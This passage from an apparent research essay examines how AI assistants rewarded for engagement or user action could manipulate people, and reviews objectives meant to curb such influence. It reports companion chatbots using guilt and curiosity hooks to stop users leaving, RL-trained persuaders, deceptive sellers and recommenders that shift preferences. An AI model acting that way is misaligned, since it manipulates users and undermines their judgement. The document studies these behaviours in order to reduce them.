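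A platform can also make its feed less divisive without losing its users. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences overall, though, so someone who judged the feeds by satisfaction alone might have dropped them, even though they made people a little less hostile.

### From feeds to conversations

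An assistant writes its own text for one person and can respond to that person's latest doubt, while a feed can only choose among things that other people have written. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) suggests that this difference tightens the loop between observing users, adapting to them and influencing them, especially if the assistant remembers earlier conversations. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to test and doesn't claim that repeated use of an assistant is harmful.

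The lesson about proxies applies well to assistants. Facebook's points rewarded comments, and publishers searched for whatever got comments. When a developer trains an assistant to get follow-up questions, the training software does the searching. Peretti could see that the score was pushing his writers towards bad content, and he wrote to Facebook about it. A warning like his is less likely when a model picks up the same habit in training, because nobody is in his position.

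The null results on attitudes apply less well to assistants. Most posts in a feed have nothing to do with any decision the reader faces, while the trader has asked her assistant about a decision she is making. The political chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested moved people by an average of 9.4 points in one conversation, several times the shifts in the feed experiments, though the scales measure different things and most of those chatbots were instructed to persuade. Still, the Facebook experiments don't show that an assistant would have little effect on people's beliefs.

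A 2025 study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues provides direct evidence of hooks in AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. LawZero lists the study among the sources for its day-trading example. The researchers looked at 1,200 goodbyes that users sent to six popular companion apps. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot replied with an emotional tactic that could delay the user's departure. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving. Others opened an information gap, for instance by mentioning a selfie the chatbot had supposedly just taken and asking if the user wanted to see it.

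The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, not enjoyment, so part of what a dashboard would have recorded as engagement came from users annoyed at the chatbot for not letting them go.

The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, so companies have some reason to avoid them. But needy and coercive messages caused the most resentment. A developer who removed the replies users complained about could end up keeping the curiosity hooks.

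Companion apps are an extreme case, because their users come for company and may want a longer conversation. It's less clear how often general assistants use such hooks, or whether their makers reward their use. Morgan and Ackerman argue in *Co-Creative Vulnerability* that praise and conversational continuity in commercial chatbots serve to retain users, and that people doing creative work may be especially susceptible because they have to be open to suggestions. Their paper proposes research on this but reports no new data.

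A tutor that rewards curiosity doesn't have to do any of this. A teacher who asks a class to predict the result of an experiment also opens a gap, then closes it by running the experiment. HeuristicEdu's curiosity term gives credit for rhetorical questions and exciting language, so it rewards only opening the gap. A reply that makes a child wonder about sunsets earns the same score whether the explanation comes next, ten messages later or never.

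A developer could check for this by copying Serra-Garcia's design and testing what people know if they stop after the first reply. When the accuracy-focused assistant tells the trader that three months is too short to separate skill from luck, she has learned the most important thing even if she never writes back. If she instead reads that professionals have a surprising test for streaks like hers and then closes the app, she has learned nothing about her own streak and may think it is the kind professionals take seriously.

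## When action is the target, and what nudge research shows

A developer who wants users to act can often record the action itself, which is better evidence than a click or a follow-up question. Health apps already do this. The phone suggests a walk, a wristband counts the steps that follow, and the software learns when suggestions get people moving. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) discuss such apps in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* and point out that trying things out on users may annoy them enough to delete the app.

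### A walking app that learns

HeartSteps is one of the best-documented examples. In its first trial, which *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes, 37 adults wore a tracker for 42 days. Up to five times a day, the app randomly sent or withheld a suggestion for physical activity, so the researchers could compare half-hours with and without one. According to *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, a suggestion added 35 steps (14%) over the next half-hour, a result just short of statistical significance. *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (2019) used the same records to estimate that deciding when to send suggestions based on the person's location would raise the step count by about 22%.

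The team then built a version that makes this choice itself, using the first trial's data to design and simulate it, as *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) explains. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, analyse how it behaved with 91 people who had mildly high blood pressure. For a week the app sent suggestions at random. After that, it went through the same steps five times a day:

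1. The app notes the person's situation, including where they are, how much they have used the app and how many suggestions they have had lately.
2. The algorithm estimates the *advantage* of sending a suggestion, meaning the expected reward with one minus the expected reward without.
3. It sends the suggestion with a probability that depends on that estimate.
4. The tracker counts steps for 30 minutes. The reward is the logarithm of the count, so going from 50 steps to 100 earns about as much as going from 500 to 1,000.
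5. Overnight, the software updates its estimates.

The probability in step 3 is

chance of sending = Φ((estimated advantage − threshold) / uncertainty), kept between 0.2 and 0.8

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. The threshold allows for the harm that a suggestion may do later, for instance by making the person tired of suggestions. Suppose the estimated advantage is 0.15 with an uncertainty of 0.10, and the threshold is 0.05. The estimate is one standard deviation above the threshold, so Φ gives 84%, and the app sends with probability 0.8. Because of that cap, the app still stays silent on at least a fifth of occasions, and so keeps learning what people do without it.

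This system has much less freedom than a chatbot. It decides only whether to send a suggestion, and it can't send one if the phone's sensors indicate that the person may be driving, whatever the expected reward.

The reward doesn't depend on what the person believes. That hardly matters when people have signed up to walk more, but it would if a developer used the same loop for the would-be day trader, logging whether users resign and learning which message works on which kind of person.

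A resignation is also much rarer than a walk. HeartSteps gets about 450 chances per person in 90 days, but the trader resigns only once, so her assistant would have to learn from other users or from an earlier sign, such as her stated intention to quit. Intentions are an imperfect stand-in for actions. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

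### Learning, or luck?

An algorithm like this can appear to have learned something about a person when it has only responded to noise. It sends more suggestions when its early estimates are high, and those estimates may be high by chance.

Ghosh and colleagues checked for this by rerunning the algorithm on simulated versions of the participants in which suggestions had no effect. Of the 63 real people with enough data, 18 had estimates that pointed the same way at least 90% of the time, which could suggest the algorithm had learned that suggestions always helped them or never did. But about a fifth of the simulated trials produced a count at least that extreme, so the 18 cases are weak evidence of such learning.

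The direction of the estimates was more informative. For 17 of the 18, the algorithm estimated that suggestions helped, and no simulated trial produced as many. The algorithm also seemed to detect real differences related to people's location and how regular their recent activity was. The designers had expected app use to matter too, and a developer who looked only at the algorithm's own estimates would have believed that it did, but these apparent effects were no more common than chance would produce.

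It's also unclear how much adapting to the person adds. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*. Only four randomised trials reported step counts fully enough to combine. Their pooled estimate is a gain of 534 steps a day, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 79 to a gain of 1,147. Trials that compared an adaptive app with usual care or no programme tended to find larger gains. In one that compared it with a plain step counter, people with the adaptive app walked 202 fewer steps a day, though that difference could be chance. Most of the adaptive apps followed fixed rules, and only two of the 37 studies used reinforcement learning or something similar, so the review is a weak test of learned prompts.

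### How large are nudge effects?

A suggestion to go for a walk is a nudge, and researchers have tested hundreds of others, including reminders, simpler letters and pension schemes that enrol people automatically. Their conclusions about whether nudges work on average depend heavily on how they account for unpublished studies.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 450 effects from over 200 studies. The average effect was 0.45 standard deviations, later corrected to 0.43. With an effect of that size, the average nudged person would be ahead of about 67% of people who weren't nudged. The paper found moderate publication bias but did not adjust its main estimate for it.

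Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for publication bias in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* by combining several statistical models of how studies go missing from the literature, giving more weight to the models that fit the data better. The last column of the table uses only the most precise result from each study.

| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, most precise results |
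|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Changing how options are arranged, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Describing options differently | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Helping people keep to intentions, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An effect of 0.04 would put the average nudged person ahead of only 52% of people who weren't nudged. The paper's title is easy to misread, because for nudges overall, the data fit a true average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one, and the most precise results slightly favour a real effect. The evidence against an effect is much stronger for descriptions and reminders, the nudges most like what a chatbot would say.

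Szaszi, Higney and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022). Their corrected average effect was −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

### How missing studies inflate an average

Suppose a reminder letter raises the share of people who claim a benefit from 20% to 21%. A hundred research teams each test it, and journals publish only the statistically significant gains. The table gives the expected results for small and large trials.

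| | 500 people per group | 10,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gain that counts as significant | 5.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Teams that find one | 6 | 42 |
| Average gain they publish | 6.1 points | 1.5 points |

The published small trials were all reported honestly, but together they exaggerate the letter's effect sixfold. A small trial can reach significance only by overestimating the effect, so readers see the six trials that did so by chance. The large trials exaggerate the effect by only half.

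These group sizes are close to those in real trials. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared 26 nudge trials from academic journals with 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies. The typical group had 484 people in the academic trials and 10,006 in the government ones. DellaVigna and Linos got the results of all the units' trials, most of which had never appeared in a paper.

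Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, from 26%, in the academic trials and by 1.4 points, from 17.2%, in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academics write up and publish only about one in ten trials that have no significant result. Correcting for that lowers the academic average to 3.2 points, with a wide margin of error. The large academic trials found gains of about one point, similar to those in the government trials.

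Missing studies may explain only part of the gap. Academics more often nudged people in person, while the units mostly sent letters and emails. Differences like these could account for up to two thirds of the gap, but they are correlated with sample size, because it's hard to nudge 10,000 people face to face. The government sample also leaves out changes to defaults, which tend to have larger effects.

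Even the 1.4 points may be a little high. In *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) found suggestive evidence that the units had under-reported results in which a nudge backfired. They also compared 32 trial plans from one of the units with its final reports. Few plans gave a sample size, and many reports left out planned secondary analyses.

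Newer reviews also find small average effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 earlier meta-analyses of nudges, boosts and financial incentives for health, money and sustainability. The average effect was 0.173 before correction and 0.063 after it. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) covered only attempts to make people's behaviour greener without paying them. Its corrected average was zero, and its main analysis found strong evidence for zero over any other value. But when the researchers dropped the models that treat small studies with large effects as a warning sign, the evidence no longer favoured either a zero or a nonzero effect.

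It seems reasonable to guess that sending everybody the same message gets one or two more people in a hundred to act.

### Who the average leaves out

The statistics blog Data Colada argues that such averages are meaningless because the studies have too little in common, and *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) makes the same objection to the 8.7-point average. An average over pension defaults and recycling leaflets doesn't predict the effect of either, but it's still useful for showing how much published studies overstate effects.

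In Kaiser and colleagues' results, the true effects still had a standard deviation of about 0.129 around the mean of 0.063 after correction. If they followed a bell curve, about 14% would be larger than 0.2 and about 31% would be negative.

A nudge also affects people differently, and it may miss the people it was meant for. In *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022) tested health labels on sugary drinks and fuel economy labels on cars. Both labels moved people in the intended direction on average, but according to the researchers' model, they may have left people worse off.

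Suppose Ann drinks four more cans of cola a week than she would choose on reflection, and Ben drinks exactly as many as he would choose. A label that makes Ben drink two fewer and doesn't affect Ann lowers the average by one can, but it corrects nobody's mistake, and Ben gives up drinks he had good reason to enjoy. A label that made only Ann drink two fewer would lower the average by the same amount and would help her.

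Prompts do sometimes help the people who most need them. Yang and colleagues' review includes a trial of activity notifications for 287 adults with high blood pressure. The notifications had no significant effect on steps overall, but they raised step counts by 4% among the less active participants.

A system that learns from an action reward learns to target people like Ben, because it finds out who responds but has no information about who needs to. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-control, reports that nudges work about as well when people know about them, but that their effect depends on whether the person already wanted the option. If so, the trader's assistant would most easily influence people who already half wanted to quit, including some with excellent plans and others who had just had three lucky months.

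### Prompts to think on the way to acting

Some interventions aim at a person's thinking just before an action, which makes them close relatives of a reward for reflection.

*Accuracy prompts* are the best tested. Before people scroll through news posts, the software asks them to judge whether a single headline is accurate, or reminds them that accuracy matters. It doesn't tell them which of the later posts are true. Pennycook and Rand (2022) combined 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*. The prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines by 10% relative to the control group. Pennycook and Rand included all their relevant experiments whatever the result, which protects this average from the problem with the reminder letter.

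An outside team had more trouble finding an effect from accuracy nudges. In *How accurate are accuracy-nudge interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) found none among their first 701 participants and a small one after adding 882 more.

The effect also shrinks on real platforms. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which some of 33 million Facebook users saw the prompts as adverts. Among people who had shared misinformation the week before, the adverts made sharing it 2.6% less likely over the next hour. On Twitter, where people saw three adverts a day for more than a week, the reduction was between 3.7% and 6.3%. Neither result shows that the adverts changed people's habits in a lasting way.

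Still, accuracy prompts have a measure of success that most reflection tools lack. The researchers counted a prompt as successful only if it made people more selective about whether what they shared was true, so one that made people share less of everything would not have qualified.

Peter John and Sanchayan Banerjee proposed *nudge plus*, a nudge with a built-in moment of reflection, partly to answer the ethical complaint that nudges bypass people's reasoning. *Sustainable dietary choices improved by reflection before a nudge in an online experiment* (Banerjee, Galizzi and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on 3,074 people in Britain. Nudging people towards greener food worked better if they had reflected first. The experiment measured choices made online on one occasion, so it can't show whether anyone's diet changed. The reflection also encouraged the same choices as the nudge. An assistant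 could use the same sequence to make people feel that they had reached its conclusion by themselves.

*Boosts* teach a skill without steering the choice. In *Teaching Bayesian reasoning in less than two hours* (2001), Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer trained some people to rewrite probabilities as counts, such as "30 of 100 plans work", and others to put the probabilities into Bayes' rule. Those who learned to use counts did better right after training and kept more of the skill in later tests. A boost like this could help the trader see that the easy test passes bad plans as well as good ones. A developer could measure her skill by giving her new problems to solve without the assistant. But a reward for action doesn't count that skill, and a user who reasons better may be harder to move to action.

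Asking people about a behaviour can change it, which psychologists call the *question-behaviour effect*. In *Increasing voting behavior by asking people if they expect to vote* (1987), Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues asked some students whether they expected to vote the next day. All of them said yes, and 86.7% voted, compared with 61.5% of students who weren't asked. The sample was tiny, and when Smith, Gerber and Orlich repeated the experiment for *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout* (2003) with over a thousand voters, the question made no difference.

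Asking people about a behaviour seems to have a small effect on whether they do it, across many behaviours. Two meta-analyses from 2016 put the effect at 0.24 standard deviations (Wood, Conner and colleagues) and 0.14 (Wilding, Conner and colleagues). It was smaller in the more careful studies and in studies of difficult behaviours. Resigning from a job is very difficult, so asking the trader once whether he or she expects to quit this year would probably do little. An assistant could ask every week, but nobody knows whether the effect would build up or the user would become irritated. The career agent's repeated demands for a decision were associated with more doubt, not more commitment.

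### Would an AI steer more strongly?

Nearly all of the nudges behind the corrected averages were fixed in advance and went to everyone in the same form, so the averages may understate how much an assistant rewarded for action could influence its users. An assistant can choose when to prompt someone, use what it knows about them and answer their objections. Recent experiments suggest that these three advantages aren't equally important.

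The health trials are the best evidence on timing, and they don't yet show that adaptive prompts beat simpler apps.

Studies disagree on how much personal information helps an AI persuade. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, politics and other basic facts, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, it was not measurably more persuasive than a human. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' far larger experiments on political persuasion, personalising the arguments added less than one point out of 100, and in Shen and colleagues' experiment, a profile of the user did not measurably help the hidden advisers. The larger studies deserve more weight, so personal data probably helps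 a little.

Conversation seems to influence choices much more than nudges do. The e-book trial also tested an ordinary nudge, listing the sponsored books first in the search results. A fifth of the books were sponsored, so readers who ignored the order would have picked one about 20% of the time. The nudge added 2.4 percentage points to that, a gain that would be normal for a nudge unit, while the chatbot instructed to persuade added about 41.

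Training could increase the effect further, which it can't do for a letter with fixed wording. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Qwen3-8B, the larger of the two main models, shifted the stubborn juror's belief by 0.37 before reinforcement learning and by 0.86 after it. The juror was also a language model, so the result may not carry over to people.

Chatbots don't always do as well when the action takes more effort, such as exercising rather than choosing between free books. *Supplementary Information C*, a supplement to a review of chatbots for physical activity, describes a trial of an exercise app called Exerbot. After a week, people using a version with humour and other social cues walked 301 more steps a day than people using a version without them, though the confidence interval just includes zero. The gain was modest, like those in the other health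 trials.

Past nudge effects are a poor guide to how much a persuasive assistant can influence easy, immediate choices, where the evidence suggests a larger effect. For decisions with serious consequences, such as resigning, no experiment here establishes how large the effect would be, and it could be as small as that of a government letter.

Even a small effect could change what many people do. If an assistant discussed resigning with a million people and persuaded an extra 1.4 in every hundred to do it, 14,000 more people would leave their jobs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size from a baseline of 17.2%, the nudge units' average, the developer would need a trial with about 12,000 users in each group.

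## Objectives that limit unwanted influence

A developer can penalise the assistant for bad tactics, as Wei and colleagues did with their prosecutor, or for mistaken actions. Both methods keep the original reward and subtract from it when these occur. Other proposals change what earns the reward, and most require the developer to know more about the user.

### Paying for truer beliefs

The most direct proposal is to pay the assistant when the user's beliefs become more accurate. Before the conversation, the user gives a probability for each of several claims that somebody can check, and afterwards gives it again. For each claim,

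reward = (starting belief − truth)² − (final belief − truth)²

where truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose the would-be day trader thinks there is a 0.7 probability that her account beat an index fund over her three good months, and the conversation raises her estimate to 0.9. If the claim is true, her squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.01 and the assistant gains 0.08. If it is false, her error rises from 0.49 to 0.81 and the assistant loses 0.32. Raising her estimate that far therefore gives the assistant a positive average reward only if the claim is more than 80% likely to be true. The assistant gets the highest average reward by moving her estimate to the probability the evidence supports.

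Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives squared error as the best-known example. Researchers already train forecasting models on such rules, as in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), but they score the model's forecasts, not a user's.

Squaring the distance from the truth matters because, without it, moving the trader from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise the reward by 0.2 if the claim was true and lower it by 0.2 if it was false. The assistant could then increase its expected reward by making her more confident whenever it thought the claim was more likely true than not. Even if it was only 60% sure, it would do best by making her certain.

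This reward also removes the advantage of the easy test that got 60 of 100 users to act on their plans. Per 100 users, the assistant earns 21 points with the perfect test, 6 with the easy test and none by staying silent. If users mistook the easy test for a perfect one and the assistant passed every plan, it would lose 49 points.

Rewarding changes in belief without checking them against a known correct answer rewards persuasion. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewards a persuader at each turn for the rise in the listener's measured beliefs, so the total reward is half the difference between the final belief and the first one, regardless of what is true.

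Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on something close to a belief-accuracy reward in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. The model wrote a paragraph on a topic, and a reader used it to forecast the answer to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer, which is also a proper score. Another model could act as the reader during training. The model learned to write statements like "I estimate a 30% chance of...". Readers' confidence matched their accuracy better than with models trained only to be factual, and accuracy was about the same. The improvement also held for scientific questions and biographies, which were not in the training data.

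Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, approach the problem from the other side and penalise false beliefs left in the listener. In their main test, a model plays a seller who wants a buyer to come and see a house. Another model estimates what the buyer believes about the house's features, and the penalty is

(distance from the facts at the end − distance from the facts at the start) / number of seller's messages

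In 60 conversations rated by people, this measure correlated more strongly with their judgments of deceptiveness (0.79) than a count of false statements did (0.61).

| Seller | Success at the task | False beliefs left |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama 8B chat model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitates a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning with the penalty | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report no significant loss of performance, but the seller trained with reinforcement learning lost about a quarter of its score. Filtered imitation halved the false beliefs with almost no loss of performance, so it is sensible to try first.

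The penalty has gaps that a developer would need to close. It treats every feature alike, so a lie about the garage is penalized no more than a lie about the wallpaper, even if only the garage decides the sale. Truths about other features can also offset the lie in the total. Dividing by the number of messages makes the penalty for the same lie smaller in a longer conversation. A seller who says nothing about the damp incurs no penalty, because the buyer's belief doesn't change. The measure also uses plain distance, which is harmless here because the seller knows the facts, but would encourage overconfidence in an assistant that doesn't know them.

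For the reflection coach, the choice of claims matters most. The coach has a reason to raise the trader's worst month and the index fund's return only if the list includes them. The assistant must also be kept from spending the conversation on trivia that the user happens to get badly wrong.

A belief-accuracy reward can't score a user's belief about whether she would prefer a riskier life unless the developer decides the correct answer, and so decides her values for her. The developer could instead ask her to predict whether she will be glad of her decision in a year and then check the prediction, but by then the decision will have changed her. If the developer adds a belief-accuracy term to a reflection reward, the reflection term will still determine the reward on every question without a known answer.

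### Penalising change the user wouldn't have made alone

Where nobody knows which beliefs or preferences are right, a developer can instead penalise departures from how the user would have changed anyway. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this on simulated users. Their recommender receives three scores, equally weighted, for the items users choose:

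- how much the users enjoy them with the preferences they now have
- how much they would have enjoyed them with their starting preferences
- how much they would have enjoyed them with the preferences they would have developed naturally

"Naturally" here means with a recommender that picks at random, which stands in for having no recommender. Changing users raises only the current score, so the recommender gains less from it than before.

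The researchers built a simulation in which a recommender can get more engagement by manipulating users towards preferences that make their choices more predictable.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

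The recommender with the highest engagement gave users nothing of value by the standards they started with. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

Those figures are for a developer who knows exactly how users change. When the researchers had to learn this from records of past sessions, training with the penalty still worked nearly as well. The learned model also ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the worst one, the unpenalised planner, scoring it 2.05 on natural preferences when the true figure was −1.09. A developer who used the estimate to decide whether a system was safe enough, rather than which of two was safer, could have approved this planner.

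With real people, no one sees the true figure. A chatbot also has no obvious counterpart to the random recommender, since the trader wouldn't have had random sentences instead. A developer could randomly deny some users the assistant and see how they change, but that gives only a group average, and the penalty depends on how this trader would have changed without the assistant.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the penalty will also apply to harmless shifts. This is a serious drawback for an assistant. If the trader would naturally have kept believing that three good months prove her talent, the penalty discourages the assistant from correcting her.

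### Scoring as if beliefs had stayed the same

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt don't charge for changing the user. They stop paying for it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, the designer names a "delicate" variable, such as political beliefs, for which it is hard to write a reward and easy to do deliberate harm. The method then works like this:

1. Choose a default action, such as staying silent.
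2. Estimate what the delicate variable would have been after the default action.
3. Score each possible action as if the variable had taken that value, while letting the action work through every other route.

In a toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The new agent treats the person's position as delicate. Its score is calculated as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, however, it takes the short path. The agent can respond to changes in the delicate variable without having a reason to cause them.

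If the trader's belief in her talent is the delicate variable, the assistant would still earn reward for drafting her resignation letter but not for flattering her. It also wouldn't earn reward for telling her the truth about her record, because the method removes the incentive to correct a belief as well as the incentive to distort it.

The method also doesn't prevent beliefs from changing. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on a simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Preferences still drifted, though more slowly than with ordinary training, and even random recommendations changed them. The method is safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people are influenced by many sources. The beliefs of someone in the middle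 of a big decision, talking to one assistant about it, seem less stable.

Measurement is even harder. The developer needs to know what the trader would do if she heard a reply but kept the beliefs she would have had without it, which never happens. Farquhar and colleagues point out that for effects that last beyond one step, experiments can't determine such quantities without further assumptions, so the developer has to rely on a simulation.

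### Freezing a model of the user

Everitt and colleagues propose a simpler version for recommenders, in which the system is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts. The developer freezes that model at the start, so altering the user doesn't seem to increase the system's reward.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that this approach does not always remove the incentive; it depends on where the model came from. Developers commonly learn such models from records of users' past behaviour, and those users had already reacted to what the system showed them.

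Suppose that, in logs from an earlier version of the trader's assistant, 5% of users named a resignation date after a plain reply, while 8% of users with similar starting opinions did so after being told they had a gift for trading. A model that predicts this outcome from the user's starting opinions and the reply will learn both rates. If developers then freeze the model and train an assistant against it, the assistant will learn to tell people they have a gift. This can happen even though the model has no separate step for the user's belief in her talent, because the 8% already includes the effect of that belief.

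Under a test proposed by Kenton and colleagues, a system is influencing people in a goal-directed way if it would behave differently had people reacted differently to its messages and the developer repeated the whole process. A system can meet this criterion even though the usual diagram of it shows no such incentive. To avoid this kind of influence, the model has to predict how people would behave if the messages did not change their beliefs, which raises the same measurement problem as path-specific objectives. Kenton and colleagues think Everitt's team probably had such a model in mind, but the original diagram doesn't distinguish it from one learned from clicks.

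The caveat matters more as developers rely more on simulated users. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulator both plays the user and supplies the reward. Assistants trained this way did better on a checklist of task requirements than assistants trained on a separate judge's scores, and took much less computing to train. Those are good reasons to adopt the method, but if the simulator learned from people whom earlier assistants had influenced, the reward will partly reflect those people's susceptibility to influence.

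### Shorter horizons and a switch for the user

Shortening the planning horizon is attractive because it needs no new measurements. In Carroll and colleagues' recommender simulation, the system that optimized one step ahead shifted users in the same direction as the one that planned further ahead, but by less. But an assistant can change a belief with one reply, so a one-step horizon may still reward unwanted influence. A shorter horizon also removes the reward for anything whose benefits take time to appear, including most teaching.

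A related method is to keep swapping which users each system serves, so that it rarely benefits from changes it has caused. Farquhar and colleagues included this in their simulation. At first, preferences drifted less because the swapping slowed learning. Later, the swapping made the recommendations more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting more.

Another option is to let the user choose the target and switch it off. The trader might ask for help listing reasons on both sides by Friday, and the assistant would earn reward only for that. The developer would no longer choose the state of mind for her, but the assistant could still influence which target she picks, and rewarding it for meeting targets would give it a reason to steer her towards easy ones.

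Switching off creates its own difficulty, as an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper on changing reward functions shows. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget the rule and order fast food. The assistant must choose between her current request and her earlier instruction, which anticipated it. If the assistant was trained on her future satisfaction, it may have learned to soothe her worries about her health, in which case it partly caused her change of mind.

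The developer also has to decide how to score a conversation that the user stops. If stopping earns no reward, the assistant gains by talking the user out of it. If the developer drops those conversations from the training data, the assistant gains by driving away users with whom it is doing badly. The developer could remove both incentives by giving the assistant the expected reward from continuing the conversation, but would have to estimate that reward correctly.

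### Rewarding what the user can do

A developer can score what users can do rather than what they believe. Buçinca and colleagues, for example, rewarded correct answers that users later gave without AI, though the resulting policy didn't measurably beat the usual design. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores the assistant's reply, which is easier to measure. When a simulated student asks for guidance without the answer, the assistant scores well if it gives useful background and withholds the answer. Like the score for the children's science tutor, this score doesn't depend on whether the student learns anything.

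Other researchers reward assistants for the user's *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions determine what happens next. Someone with four possible actions can have two bits of empowerment if each action reliably leads to a different outcome, but has none if all four lead to the same outcome. The developer doesn't need to know what the user wants, so the assistant has no stated goal to push the user towards.

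*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to code completion. The software cuts a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the rest is. It then trains the assistant to write the longest continuation that stays above a set level of predictability, and then stop. The assistant writes the routine code and leaves real choices to the programmer.

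In a study with 18 people, 78% said they preferred this assistant to one that wrote up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. With a simulated programmer, the method raised the success rate by an average of 192% over an assistant trained by plain imitation. All the problems came from programming contests, and the study didn't measure what people could do afterwards without the assistant.

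Training on finished text can help limit unwanted influence because it involves no user reaction that the assistant could learn to produce. An assistant trained this way might work out the trader's returns after tax and leave the decision about resigning to her. But important decisions can also be predictable. If nearly everyone who writes the way she does goes on to resign, a model will find her resignation predictable and may write it for her.

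Empowerment also does not directly account for truth or values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses a different notion, under which an assistant disempowers someone if it leaves them with a distorted picture of the facts or replaces their value judgments with its own, even if the intent is kind. A person with many options could still be disempowered in this sense.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, come closer to joining the two. They consider a wide range of goals a person might have and estimate the chance of attaining each, using a model of how people actually behave, including their limited knowledge and reasoning. A person's power is

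log₂ (sum over goals of chance²)

Squaring gives extra weight to goals the person can reach reliably. A false belief that would cause the trader to make bad choices lowers her chances and so her score, which gives the assistant a reason to inform her. The proposal is theoretical so far, with experiments left to a companion paper, and it depends entirely on the model of human behaviour. It may also discourage commitment. Resigning would remove some of the trader's options, so an assistant rewarded for keeping her options open could have a reason to keep her undecided, even if she has thought it through and wants to go.

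Increasing one person's options can reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants in small grid worlds to increase a user's empowerment while a bystander pursued separate goals. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, for instance because the assistant moved boxes into the bystander's way. If the trader has a husband who depends on her salary, an assistant that increases her options could similarly reduce his. Heitzig and Potham's full objective adds up the power of everyone affected and gives the most weight to those with the least, but it requires the developer to model the husband too.

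### What each option costs

| Change to the objective | What the developer must know | What help it discourages or leaves unrewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for truer beliefs | The user's beliefs before and after, and the right answers | Help with questions of value |
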